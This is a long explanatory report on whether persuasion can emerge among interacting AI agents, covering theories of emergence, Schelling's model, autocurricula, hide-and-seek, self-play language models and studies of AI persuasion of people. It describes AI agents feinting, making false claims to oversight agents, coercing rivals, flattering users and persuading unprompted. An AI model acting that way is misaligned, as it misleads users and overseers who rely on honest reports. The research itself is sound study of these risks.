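# Emergent persuasion in multi-agent systems: whether it can arise from interaction without being designed

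## What emergence, persuasion and "not designed" mean

Emergent persuasion is influence that one artificial agent gains over another agent, or over a person, without anyone having intended it. It is studied in multi-agent systems, where several computer programs act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Such programs now schedule meetings, review code and collaborate on research, and much of their communication is in ordinary language. Sometimes one agent persuades another to do something that no instruction mentioned. Researchers disagree about whether this ability arises from the interaction, comes from the agents' training, or is unknowingly built into the set-up by the experimenters.

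Whether persuasion can emerge from interaction without being designed depends heavily on how one defines "emergent", "persuasion" and "not designed". Examples are easy to find if "emergent" means only that a behaviour surprised its makers, and even easier if "persuasion" covers every case in which one agent copies another. But if "not designed" excludes anything a program could have picked up from human writing, almost nothing that current AI systems do with words counts, however it arose. People who seem to disagree about the evidence are often just using different definitions.

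### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and can affect those surroundings, including other agents. A program that watches prices on an exchange and places orders is an agent. So is a computer game character that learns to hide from its pursuers.

Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting its output to actions such as sending a message, running a search or placing a bid.

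A language model is first trained on large text collections. In post-training, developers then shape how it behaves by showing it examples of the answers they want, or by having people rate its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can have effects the developers did not intend. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, as a known side effect of training on human ratings.

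That kind of post-training is a form of reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a scoring rule produces a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the model's weights to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. The procedure uses only the reward, so if flattery, bluffing or a well-timed argument raises it, the agent will tend to do more of those things, even if the designer never thought of them.

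### Emergence, weak and strong

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known statement of the scientific idea of emergence. Anderson, a physicist, accepted reductionism, the thesis that the same fundamental laws govern all matter. But he denied that knowing these laws is enough to work out what large collections of matter will do. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. He gave the example of superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in certain cold materials, which physicists explained only thirty years after they had all the laws they needed.

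Anderson's point leaves open how wide the gap between the parts and the whole is. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He also rejects a looser usage, on which a whole has an emergent property whenever none of its parts has that property, because it is too broad to be useful and would give even filing cabinets and decks of cards many emergent properties.

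*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the weak kind more exactly. In a system of many parts, the microdynamic is the rule that takes the parts' states from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system, made up wholly of the states of its parts, is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting arrangement and any chance events. Simulation means applying the microdynamic repeatedly until the moment of interest, and for a weakly emergent state no formula can skip the intermediate steps.

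Bedau means this as a fact about the system, not about anyone's ignorance, since even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to run the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later defence of the idea, reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that weak emergence makes sense only as a claim about what observers can know. For AI agents, the more useful warning is that surprising behaviour need not be emergent. No developer has read more than a small fraction of the text that a large language model trained on, so plenty of the model's behaviour will surprise its developer even though it comes only from that text.

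The debate over AI persuasion concerns only weak emergence. An agent's next message follows from its weights, the text in front of it and some random draws, and someone who recorded all of these could in principle reproduce the conversation. Nobody in the debate needs a further force that acts on the agents from above. Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". Even someone who agrees with Chalmers that consciousness is strongly emergent can accept that strong emergence has no bearing on how one program persuades another.

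### Schelling's counters

The example of emergence that most people meet first is the economist Thomas Schelling's. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) scatters 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it, or on fewer squares if it is at the edge of the board. At least half of them must be of its own kind, and a counter that falls short moves to the nearest empty square where the condition holds. At the start, 43 counters fell short. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so some counters that had met the condition no longer do and have to move as well. The moves continue until every counter meets the condition.

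In the random starting position, the share of neighbours of the same kind averaged 53% for one kind of counter and 46% for the other. When the moving stopped, the averages were about 83% and 80%. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54, or from roughly 10% of the population to 40%. When Schelling ran the same starting position with a different order of moves, two-thirds of the counters ended up with no neighbour of the other kind.

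The rule does not require this segregation. On a full board, a chequered pattern would give every counter the half that it needs. Segregation also does not rise in simple proportion to the threshold. With a threshold of about one-third it was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, while a threshold of one-half gave more than four. Schelling traced the jump to three effects that reinforce one another. A higher threshold makes more counters discontented at the start, puts each mover among more of its own kind, and dislodges more of the counters that were content before.

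In Bedau's terms, the movement rule is D, the random scatter is the external condition, and the clustered board is P. One finds out how clustered the board gets by playing the game. Schelling did this by hand, and he told his readers they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

In one variant of his model, Schelling dropped the ratio and had each counter seek three neighbours of its own kind, indifferent to the other kind. The result looked much the same, with just over 75% like neighbours and 38% of the counters without any unlike neighbour. An observer therefore cannot infer the rule from the final pattern. Likewise, an observer who sees a group of AI agents settle on one opinion cannot conclude that any of them set out to convince the rest.

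Showing that interaction can produce a pattern is useful, but it does not establish that interaction produced the pattern in a particular case. Schelling left organised discrimination and economic sorting out of his model, and granted that the process he described might rank only third among the causes of racial segregation in the United States. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry that greatly admires the work, goes further and denies that the process had anything to do with how American segregation began.

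### A pattern in the group or an ability in the agent

In Schelling's game, a pattern emerges across the whole population, but no counter learns anything. Each one follows the same rule at the end as at the beginning, and would follow it on a new board too.

Persuasion could be emergent in this sense if the opinions in a large group of agents drifted together through thousands of small exchanges, none of them skilful, in a way that nobody could have predicted without running the system. The effect would be real and possibly dangerous, but it would not mean that any agent had become persuasive.

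A stronger claim is that interaction gives a single agent a new ability. The agent must be able to do something afterwards that it could not do before, and it should keep that ability when it is placed among different agents. Bedau's other main example, a model by Norman Packard, is of this kind. Simulated creatures carry genes that determine how they respond to their surroundings, and those that find enough resources reproduce, with mutations. Because the creatures consume the resources and collide with one another, what each needs to survive depends partly on the strategies of the others and keeps changing. By the end, individual creatures differ from their ancestors and gather resources more efficiently. Agents trained together with reinforcement learning are in a comparable position, with changes to their weights in place of changes to genes.

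In many experiments with groups of language models, the weights stay fixed while the agents talk. Only the text given to each agent changes, which includes the conversation so far and perhaps notes it saved earlier. Such a group can show new population-level patterns within minutes. But to establish that one of its members acquired an ability, a researcher would have to show either that training continued during the interaction, or that the notes made the agent more persuasive and would do so again with listeners it had never met.

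### Persuasion and its neighbours

Suppose two firms each use an agent to buy second-hand machine parts on an online exchange, and both agents are bidding for the same lot of bearings. One agent, the speaker, truthfully tells the other, the listener, that the seller's last two shipments arrived late and that a larger lot goes on sale on Monday. The listener withdraws its bid, and the speaker gets the lot at the opening price.

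This is persuasion because the speaker used information, argument or framing to change what the listener believed or preferred, and so what it did. If the speaker had made up the late shipments, that would have been deception, which works by causing a false belief. If it had warned that it would outbid the rival on every lot for a month unless the rival withdrew, that would have been coercion, which works by threatening or imposing costs. If the rival had withdrawn because it saw four other bidders withdraw, that would have been conformity, which means adopting a choice because others hold it. Conformity does not need a speaker, and an agent that conforms may still offer good reasons when asked.

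This report follows *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) in distinguishing persuasion, deception and coercion by the process that shapes the listener's decision. Persuasion makes the requested action the one the listener prefers. Deception changes the factual premises from which the listener reasons. It takes separate skills, because the speaker has to find out what the listener cannot check and then keep a false story consistent. Coercion changes the incentives but not the premises. One agent can coerce another by threatening its ability to complete tasks, the tools it relies on or its performance scores.

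Real conversations mix these kinds of persuasion. When Smith and colleagues told agents to persuade without fabricating anything, 57% of the conversations with agents in an oversight role still contained a false claim.

Their definition is too narrow for the present question because it covers only strategic and deliberate influence and explicitly excludes other kinds. That is sensible in an experiment where the researchers tell the agents what to aim at. When nobody has given the agents an aim, whether they have one is part of the dispute, and a definition should not settle it in advance. A broader definition would also include routine messages, such as one saying that the warehouse closes at noon on Fridays, because they change beliefs too. The cases worth arguing over are those in which the choice of message depends on the result. For example, the speaker would have picked other facts if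 it had wanted its rival to stay in the bidding.

Three more terms distinguish what is being measured. An attempt is an effort to persuade, success is the measured change in the listener, and capability is the power to produce that change reliably across listeners and topics. The first two terms come from Chang and colleagues, who say a model attempts persuasion when it advocates a position, argues only one side or uses rhetorical techniques, whether or not the user's belief changes. They measure only attempts, arguing that an attempt reveals the model's propensity to persuade and may do harm even when it fails.

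An agent can attempt persuasion constantly and convince nobody, or succeed once because the listener was gullible. In the bearings case, the rival might have withdrawn in response to any message. Smith and colleagues found that a model's influence varies a good deal with the model it is trying to influence, so success against one listener is weak evidence of capability. Two questions in the debate are easy to confuse: whether agents persuade when nobody tells them to, and whether interaction made them able to persuade. Counting attempts goes a long way towards answering the first, but answering the second requires knowing their capability before and after the interaction.

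### Three ways to design a behaviour

Developers can put a behaviour into an agent through instruction, reward or training data. An instructed behaviour is one that somebody told the agent to carry out. A rewarded behaviour is one that was reinforced during training. A trained-in behaviour is one that was already present in the training data, either in the original text collections or in the examples used for post-training. Saying "nobody designed it" is often true but misleading, because a behaviour that nobody instructed can still come from reward or training data.

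Rewards for persuasion can be direct or indirect. A reward is direct when the scoring rule rewards a change in a listener's belief or choice itself, such as by giving a point for every rival that withdraws. It is indirect when the rule rewards some other outcome that influence helps bring about, such as a low purchase price. A designer who chooses an indirect reward may never have thought about persuasion.

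In the bearings example, the firm's instruction was to buy the lot as cheaply as possible, and it didn't mention rivals or messages. The persuasion was therefore undesigned in the sense that the firm didn't ask for it. But what happened before the instruction matters a great deal.

Suppose the agent runs on an ordinary language model with no special training in trade. The model's training text included negotiation manuals, sales letters and many arguments in which one person persuades another. The behaviour was therefore trained-in, even though the model was never rewarded for trading, and the exchange only gave the agent an occasion to use it.

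Suppose instead that the developer trained this model further by reinforcement learning in a simulated market, rewarding it for the money saved on each purchase. Messages that made other bidders leave would lower the price and so increase the reward. The persuasion would then be indirectly rewarded as well as trained-in, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

Or suppose the agent never saw any human text. It began by sending random signals to other learning agents and, after millions of rounds, arrived at signals that reliably made a rival withdraw. Nobody instructed the agent to do this, and no training data contained it. A reward still indirectly encouraged the behavior, because the agent would have learned nothing without one. If the rival withdrew because it learned something about the lot from the signals, and not because it took them as a warning of a costly bidding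 war, this would be the cleanest example of persuasion created by interaction.

The same visible act, a message followed by a withdrawn bid, fits all of these histories. They all count as emergent persuasion if "undesigned" means only that nobody instructed the behaviour, but none do if it also means that no reward or training data contributed, and it is hard to see how any learning agent could meet that stricter standard. The literature leans towards the permissive definition. Chang and colleagues use "emergent" for persuasion that no prompt asked for, even in models they had themselves trained on examples of persuasive writing. They have a practical reason to care about unprompted behaviour whatever its source, because they read the EU's AI Act as prohibiting systems that have a manipulative effect by accident as well as those built for the purpose. But someone who wants to know what interaction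 can create needs a different definition.

The disputed cases lie between clearly designed and clearly emergent persuasion. To count as arising from interaction without design, persuasion should be neither instructed nor directly rewarded, and the agent should have been unable to do it before it interacted with other agents.

There are three competing views on how much of the evidence shows persuasion emerging from interaction without being designed. The first is that interaction between learning agents creates new abilities, because each agent that adapts makes the problem harder for the others, and persuasion can be among the solutions they find. The second is that language models already have the ability from human text and post-training, and interaction only draws it out, which researchers call elicitation. The third is that many of the reported cases come from the experiment itself,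 in which a prompt, an assigned role or a scoring rule supplied the persuasion that researchers then observed.

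## The view that interaction between learning agents creates new abilities

The view that interaction creates abilities starts from the idea that an agent learning by itself can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player game on a 19-by-19 board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia, and all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

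Leibo and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, hypothesized that agents who learn together can supply each other with new problems to solve. Researchers at DeepMind were training agents in elaborate simulated worlds, but an agent gets only as clever as its world requires, and building new worlds by hand is slow.

### How agents set problems for one another

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of training tasks that a researcher arranges to make a difficult skill learnable. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate a series of challenges for each other by adapting.

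Suppose two agents play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss. When the first agent finds a strategy that works, the second agent's old behaviour gets less reward, so training moves the agent away from it, even without curiosity or an instruction to try something else. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Once the second agent finds a reply, the first agent's strategy stops working, and it too faces a new problem that no designer chose.

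Each agent also has to learn how to carry out its strategy. Blocking a doorway, for example, requires learning the sequence of movements that gets a heavy box into it. When one side changes its strategy, the other side therefore has new skills to learn.

The same steps could in principle lead to persuasion. Suppose the agents bidding for bearings keep learning from the prices they pay, and one finds that mentioning late shipments makes rivals withdraw. Rivals that withdraw miss good lots, so they learn to ignore such messages. The speaker then learns to send messages that are harder to dismiss, perhaps ones that cite delivery records a rival can check. As rivals learn to check the records, speakers learn which ones to cite. After enough rounds, the speakers might be good at choosing evidence for a particular listener, although neither firm set them that task.

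Leibo and colleagues claim only that this happens under certain conditions. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another, players can cycle through the same strategies forever. Agents that stop meeting an old strategy may also forget how to beat it, and the strategy can then return. Speakers and listeners could get stuck in the same way. If listeners learn to discount flattery, speakers might switch to statistics. Listeners might then learn to discount statistics but forget about flattery, leaving speakers no more persuasive than at the start. The usual remedy in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, is to include many older versions among the opponents.

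Cooperation can produce an autocurriculum too. A group that shares a pasture does better if it punishes members who overgraze, but each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Reputations can help to solve that problem, but they create a new one because members can try to inflate their own. Here too, agents would gain from influencing what others believe, even though no one had rewarded influence directly.

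### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of the mechanism. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. Each game had movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab an object or lock an object in place. Each hider got a reward of 1 at every moment when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody got any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents were never directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

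The agents went through six stages:

| Who adapted | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders | They build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers | They use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders | They move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
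| Seekers | They climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | They lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets agents move themselves without touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore hold onto it and slide it across the floor.

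The sequence is good evidence that agents can drive one another to behaviour that nobody planned or directly rewarded. It is less clear whether they gained abilities they could use elsewhere. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had been trained to explore, through rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. On three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished slightly ahead of both groups. Two of these tasks tested memory and navigation, and the third was to place boxes on marked spots. On a task that involved counting hidden boxes, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore.

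On the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and reached the same final score, even though the task seems similar to what the hiders had practised for hundreds of millions of games. On the tasks that involved handling objects, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that where transfer succeeded, the agents reused their ways of representing the world, and that their skills were too entangled to reuse. If persuasion can be this specific too, an agent could learn to persuade its training partners without getting better at persuading anyone else.

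The result also depended on many design choices. All six stages appeared with randomly placed walls, but only four appeared without walls, and only two when there were no walls and each team had one agent. During training, the component that estimates future reward had access to the whole scene, including what the agents could not see. Without that access, the agents never got past using ramps on the same computing budget. The designers built a world in which agents could learn these strategies, although they did not choose the strategies themselves.

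### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Two years earlier, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had trained simulated bodies to wrestle and take penalty kicks. Some of the behaviour they report is closer to influence than anything in hide-and-seek. A kicker learned to dart left and right near the ball, which they describe as a way to fool the defender. In one run of the wrestling game, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The agents got no reward for feinting itself, but during the first 10–15% of training they did get extra reward for basics such as standing up and approaching the ball, because otherwise they would almost never have won by chance.

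A feint works by making the opponent expect the wrong thing. If an expectation in a small neural network counts as a belief, feinting is a simple form of deception. It arose from competition, without any human text.

Bansal and colleagues also found that some of the gains carried over to new conditions. A wrestler trained without wind stayed upright in a light simulated wind for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. But agents that trained for a long time against one opponent became specialised to it and did badly against opponents from other training runs. Training a pool of agents together made the humanoid wrestlers more robust, but it made little difference for four-legged ones.

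### Successors with language models

These experiments trained small networks from scratch. More recent researchers start from language models, which brings the mechanism closer to persuasion but makes it harder to say where an ability came from. The use of the term "autocurriculum" has also changed. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it for a single model that picks its training problems based on its own performance, with no second agent.

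*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) staged an arms race between computer programs in Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and a selection procedure kept those that did best against all earlier champions. When the programs had only one fixed opponent, they became specialists, and any one of them beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Later programs became more general as the list of past champions they had to beat grew. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour.

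This supports the claim that changing opponents produce broader ability than a fixed opponent does. However, the ability was in the programs. The language model supplied informed guesses, and its weights did not have to change. Kumar and colleagues point out that random changes could in principle do the same job, but that some prior knowledge is crucial for an efficient search in a game where most changes break the program.

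In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) updated the weights of language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with reward only for winning. One model's average score across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the test problems had been part of this training. Training against random opponents did not produce such gains. Training against fixed opponents helped at first, but progress levelled off once the model had found weaknesses to exploit.

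Liu and colleagues see further support in the self-play model's win rate, which stayed at about half against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. They interpret this as a sign that the opponent improved along with the model. But the win rate would also be about half if both had stopped improving, an ambiguity that Baker and colleagues had warned about in competitive training. The gains on outside tests are therefore better evidence.

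Their results on the games that involve influence give the view less support. In negotiations against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won 33.2% and the one trained only on negotiation won 39.1%, while an ordinary model, post-trained to follow instructions, won 46.2%. In another game, which none of the models had trained on, one player tries to get the other to accept a false statement as true. The model without self-play or instruction training won 49.6% of these games, and the one trained on all three games won 84.0%. But the ordinary instruction-following model won 75.5%, and a model that had practised only noughts and crosses won 79.9%. Noughts and crosses involves no persuasion, so most of the gain probably came from something more general, such as following the rules of a game reliably.

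*SPICE* (2025), which describes a rival training method, notes that *SPIRAL* needs carefully designed game environments, an objection people also make about hide-and-seek. Experiments that test whether training for other goals makes models more persuasive address the question more directly than any of these games do.

### The argument from biology

The agents in hide-and-seek could not send messages. Supporters of the view can point to evolution to argue that competition could produce persuasion as well as the use of boxes, since similar arms races seem to have produced animals that influence one another.

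In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that the problems posed by other members of the group drove the evolution of primate intelligence. Leibo and colleagues present this as an autocurriculum in which an animal that can manipulate its companions rises in the hierarchy, but cleverer companions are harder to manipulate, so each generation needs more intelligence than the last, until anatomy stops the brain from growing. The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea under the name "Machiavellian intelligence" and collected reports of deception among primates. In one, a young baboon screamed as if under attack when he came across an adult who had just dug up food. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food.

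The main objection is that social life may not have caused primates' large brains. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared many primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than measures of social life did. A simpler explanation for stories like the baboon's is also available, since the animal could have learned that screaming sometimes leads to food. This second objection is weaker for AI agents, because it means that influence can come from learning by reward alone, without any insight into other minds.

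The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, whose earlier work on arms races both Leibo and Baker cite, applied the idea to communication in 1984. A dog draws back its lips before it bites. Rivals that notice this can retreat in time, so selection favours noticing it. Once rivals retreat at the sight of teeth, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without biting, so selection favours bluffing. Selection then favours rivals that can tell a bluff from a real threat. Krebs and Dawkins called the two roles manipulator and mind-reader. They expected signals to become loud and repetitive, like advertising, where the two sides' interests conflict, and more like whispering where they coincide.

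Critics object that receivers can ignore a signal, and do better to ignore it if it misleads them more often than it helps. Sending it is then pointless. Manipulation can therefore last only if the signal is useful often enough, or if something keeps most senders honest. The same condition applies to AI agents that learn whether to listen, and it limits how far an arms race can go.

The biological argument most relevant to persuasion comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to convince others and for judging the arguments others produce. Listeners who can't be sure that a speaker is honest can still examine the speaker's reasons, so giving reasons lets people communicate even when they don't fully trust each other. This theory would explain why people easily find arguments for their own side and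 are more critical of other people's. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) builds on it, suggesting that reasoning doesn't require biology and that groups of AI systems might therefore reproduce it.

Reasoning is also useful to someone alone, for instance in planning a journey or finding a fault in an engine, so it may have evolved for that and served argument later. Recent work on language models shows how hard these two uses are to separate. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. The models' written reasoning came to look more like a conversation, with self-questioning and changes of perspective. Kim and colleagues connect this with Mercier and Sperber's theory. But each model was working alone, so the need to convince another agent can't be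 what made argument useful to it. The models had also already been trained on a great deal of human conversation.

### From tools to arguments

Even if all three biological theories are right, they make it plausible only that competition between learning agents will produce some form of influence, not likely that the influence will be persuasion. A dog that bares its teeth is using coercion, and if it is bluffing, it is also using deception. Agents trained to win use whatever method works, so they have little reason to persuade rivals they can restrain by force. In one variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, and boxed them in.

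Persuasion benefits a speaker only when the agents can send messages that can carry information, the listener controls something the speaker cannot simply take, and the listener gains enough from listening to keep doing it. A designer who sets up these conditions does much to make persuasion possible, but has not designed it, just as Baker and colleagues did not design box surfing.

Another difficulty is that each hide-and-seek game gave the agents much less experience than an animal gets in its life, though a shortage of games may not be the problem. In one measured run, the agents needed 132 million games to reach the fourth stage, and computers played them in 34 hours. Each game lasted 240 time steps in a small arena, while an animal's life includes feeding, kinship, alliances and rivals who remember it. Evolution could also change the brain itself, whereas this kind of training adjusts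 the weights of a network whose structure somebody has already chosen.

Starting from a language model avoids much of this difficulty, because the agents already have a language to argue in. But any skill at persuasion may then come from the model's training, as it did for the bidding agent that ran on an ordinary language model.

### What the view predicts

If interaction creates the ability to persuade, an agent should fail to persuade listeners before it trains with other agents, however skilfully researchers prompt it. After training with agents that adapt to it, it should persuade even listeners who took no part in the training. On the view that human text and post-training had already supplied the ability, a good enough prompt should reveal it before the agents interact. On the view that a prompt, role or scoring rule in the experiment produces the persuasion, it should disappear when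 researchers remove that feature, even after long interaction.

The view also predicts that speakers' progress depends on whether the listeners keep learning. If researchers stop the listeners from learning, speakers should improve until they have found the listeners' weaknesses and then level off, as the models in *SPIRAL* did against fixed opponents. If the listeners keep learning, the speakers should keep improving. Researchers could test this by saving copies of both throughout training and pairing speakers with listeners from different stages. Late speakers should easily convince early listeners, and early speakers should fail with late ones. If early speakers succeed again with late listeners, the agents have been cycling through the same strategies instead of improving.

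## The view that interaction draws out what training put there

Language models train on a great deal of writing in which people try to change one another's minds. To predict the next line of a negotiation, a model has to learn which offers tend to follow which objections. Post-training can then add habits that help in an argument, such as answering the point the other person raised and sounding confident. On this view, if two language models were bidding for the same lot of bearings, one could talk the other out of its bid without the two having practiced against each other.

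Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta presented in 2022, learned different skills from the two sources. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and it did well against people in an online league. Self-play, kept close to the way people play, helped it choose its moves, but it learned to write its messages from the ones that people had exchanged in tens of thousands of online games.

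There is a lot of evidence that a prompt alone can make a model persuasive before it has learned anything from other agents, although most of that evidence comes from conversations with people.

### How well models persuade people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to almost 77,000 adults in the UK about political issues, and told the models which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

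Models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average. Models prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some prompts based on psychological theories, such as one to reframe the issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Changing the prompt changed how persuasive the models were without changing their weights, which is a clear case of elicitation.

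Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but the gain depended on the method. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which produced no significant gain. They also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the original model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor picked one. This added 2.3 points to the opinion shift the open models produced. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

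The predictor never changed the model that wrote the replies. Llama could already write every reply that won someone over, but it didn't reliably pick the right one. This fits the view well. The same procedure added only about 0.6 points on average for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the predictor less to choose from.

Ordinary post-training by developers mattered too. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe differed only in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. That is more than the 3.2 points their trend predicts from training a model with 100 times as much computation. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether persuasion was a goal or a side effect.

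*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the winners of a persuasion tournament for the public. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Prizes went up to £1,000.

The models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.6 more than the tournament winners and 5.9 more than the canvassers. Their lead over ordinary members of the public was 8.2 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

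The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they can say. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Training on text provides both a store of facts and the ability to write fluently, so a model does not need practice against rivals to have this advantage.

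Some of those facts were wrong, which makes the persuasion harder to distinguish from deception. In the 2025 experiments, prompting one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other prompts. But telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

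The coaching also provides some evidence about what interaction can teach. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The debaters may have typed too slowly to copy the AI, so this is weak evidence about what one model could learn from another.

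These effects are large at first, but they fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Together, the two sets of experiments show that language models can become very good at persuading people without competing against other agents. But the researchers instructed every model to persuade, so the experiments don't show that models persuade people without being told to.

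### Persuading without being asked

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) studied everyday conversations with five language models where the situation did not necessarily call for persuasion, and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of them. The models relied heavily on logical appeals and numbers, much like the models that did best in the political experiments, but they appealed more to emotion in conversations about mental health.

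How surprising this is depends on what counts as persuasion. A model that gives reasons and figures when asked about mortgages is appealing to logic, but it may also just be answering the question. Poungpeth measured how often techniques appeared, which is closer to counting attempts at persuasion than to measuring whether they succeeded.

Chang and colleagues ran a stricter test by taking a benchmark that instructs a model to persuade a doubtful user of some claim and removing the instruction. The benchmark has 600 claims of six kinds, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping. For each claim, a simulated user said they didn't believe it or disagreed with it, and another language model judged whether the reply tried to persuade them otherwise. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through ordinary post-training.

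Without any instruction to persuade, Qwen tried to do so for 91% of the harmless facts, 59% of the harmless opinions, 78% of the controversial claims, 23% of the conspiracy theories and none of the plainly harmful acts.

The 91% is less alarming than it sounds, because the judge may count it as attempted persuasion when the model explains a true claim to a user who doubts it, and correcting mistakes is part of an assistant's job. The rates for opinions and controversial claims are more interesting, since there the model took sides without being asked. Even so, the model already had this tendency before the conversation began, since Qwen had no other agents to learn from and the user was a simulation.

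Chang and colleagues then tried two ways of changing the model's behaviour. One was steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate results it calculates to produce each word. They used patterns that push a model towards being evil, flattering its user or making things up. Qwen took on these traits, but it didn't consistently try to persuade more often. With the pattern for making things up, for example, the rate of persuasion attempts rose from 24% to 28% for conspiracy theories but fell slightly for most other kinds of claim. A pattern built from the benchmark's examples of persuasion worked no better.

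The other method, fine-tuning (training the model further on a small set of examples), had much larger effects. One set consisted of stereotypically evil answers. For the other, which was meant to be benign, Chang and colleagues took an existing collection of arguments about 56 uncontroversial topics and removed the 280 arguments written to deceive.

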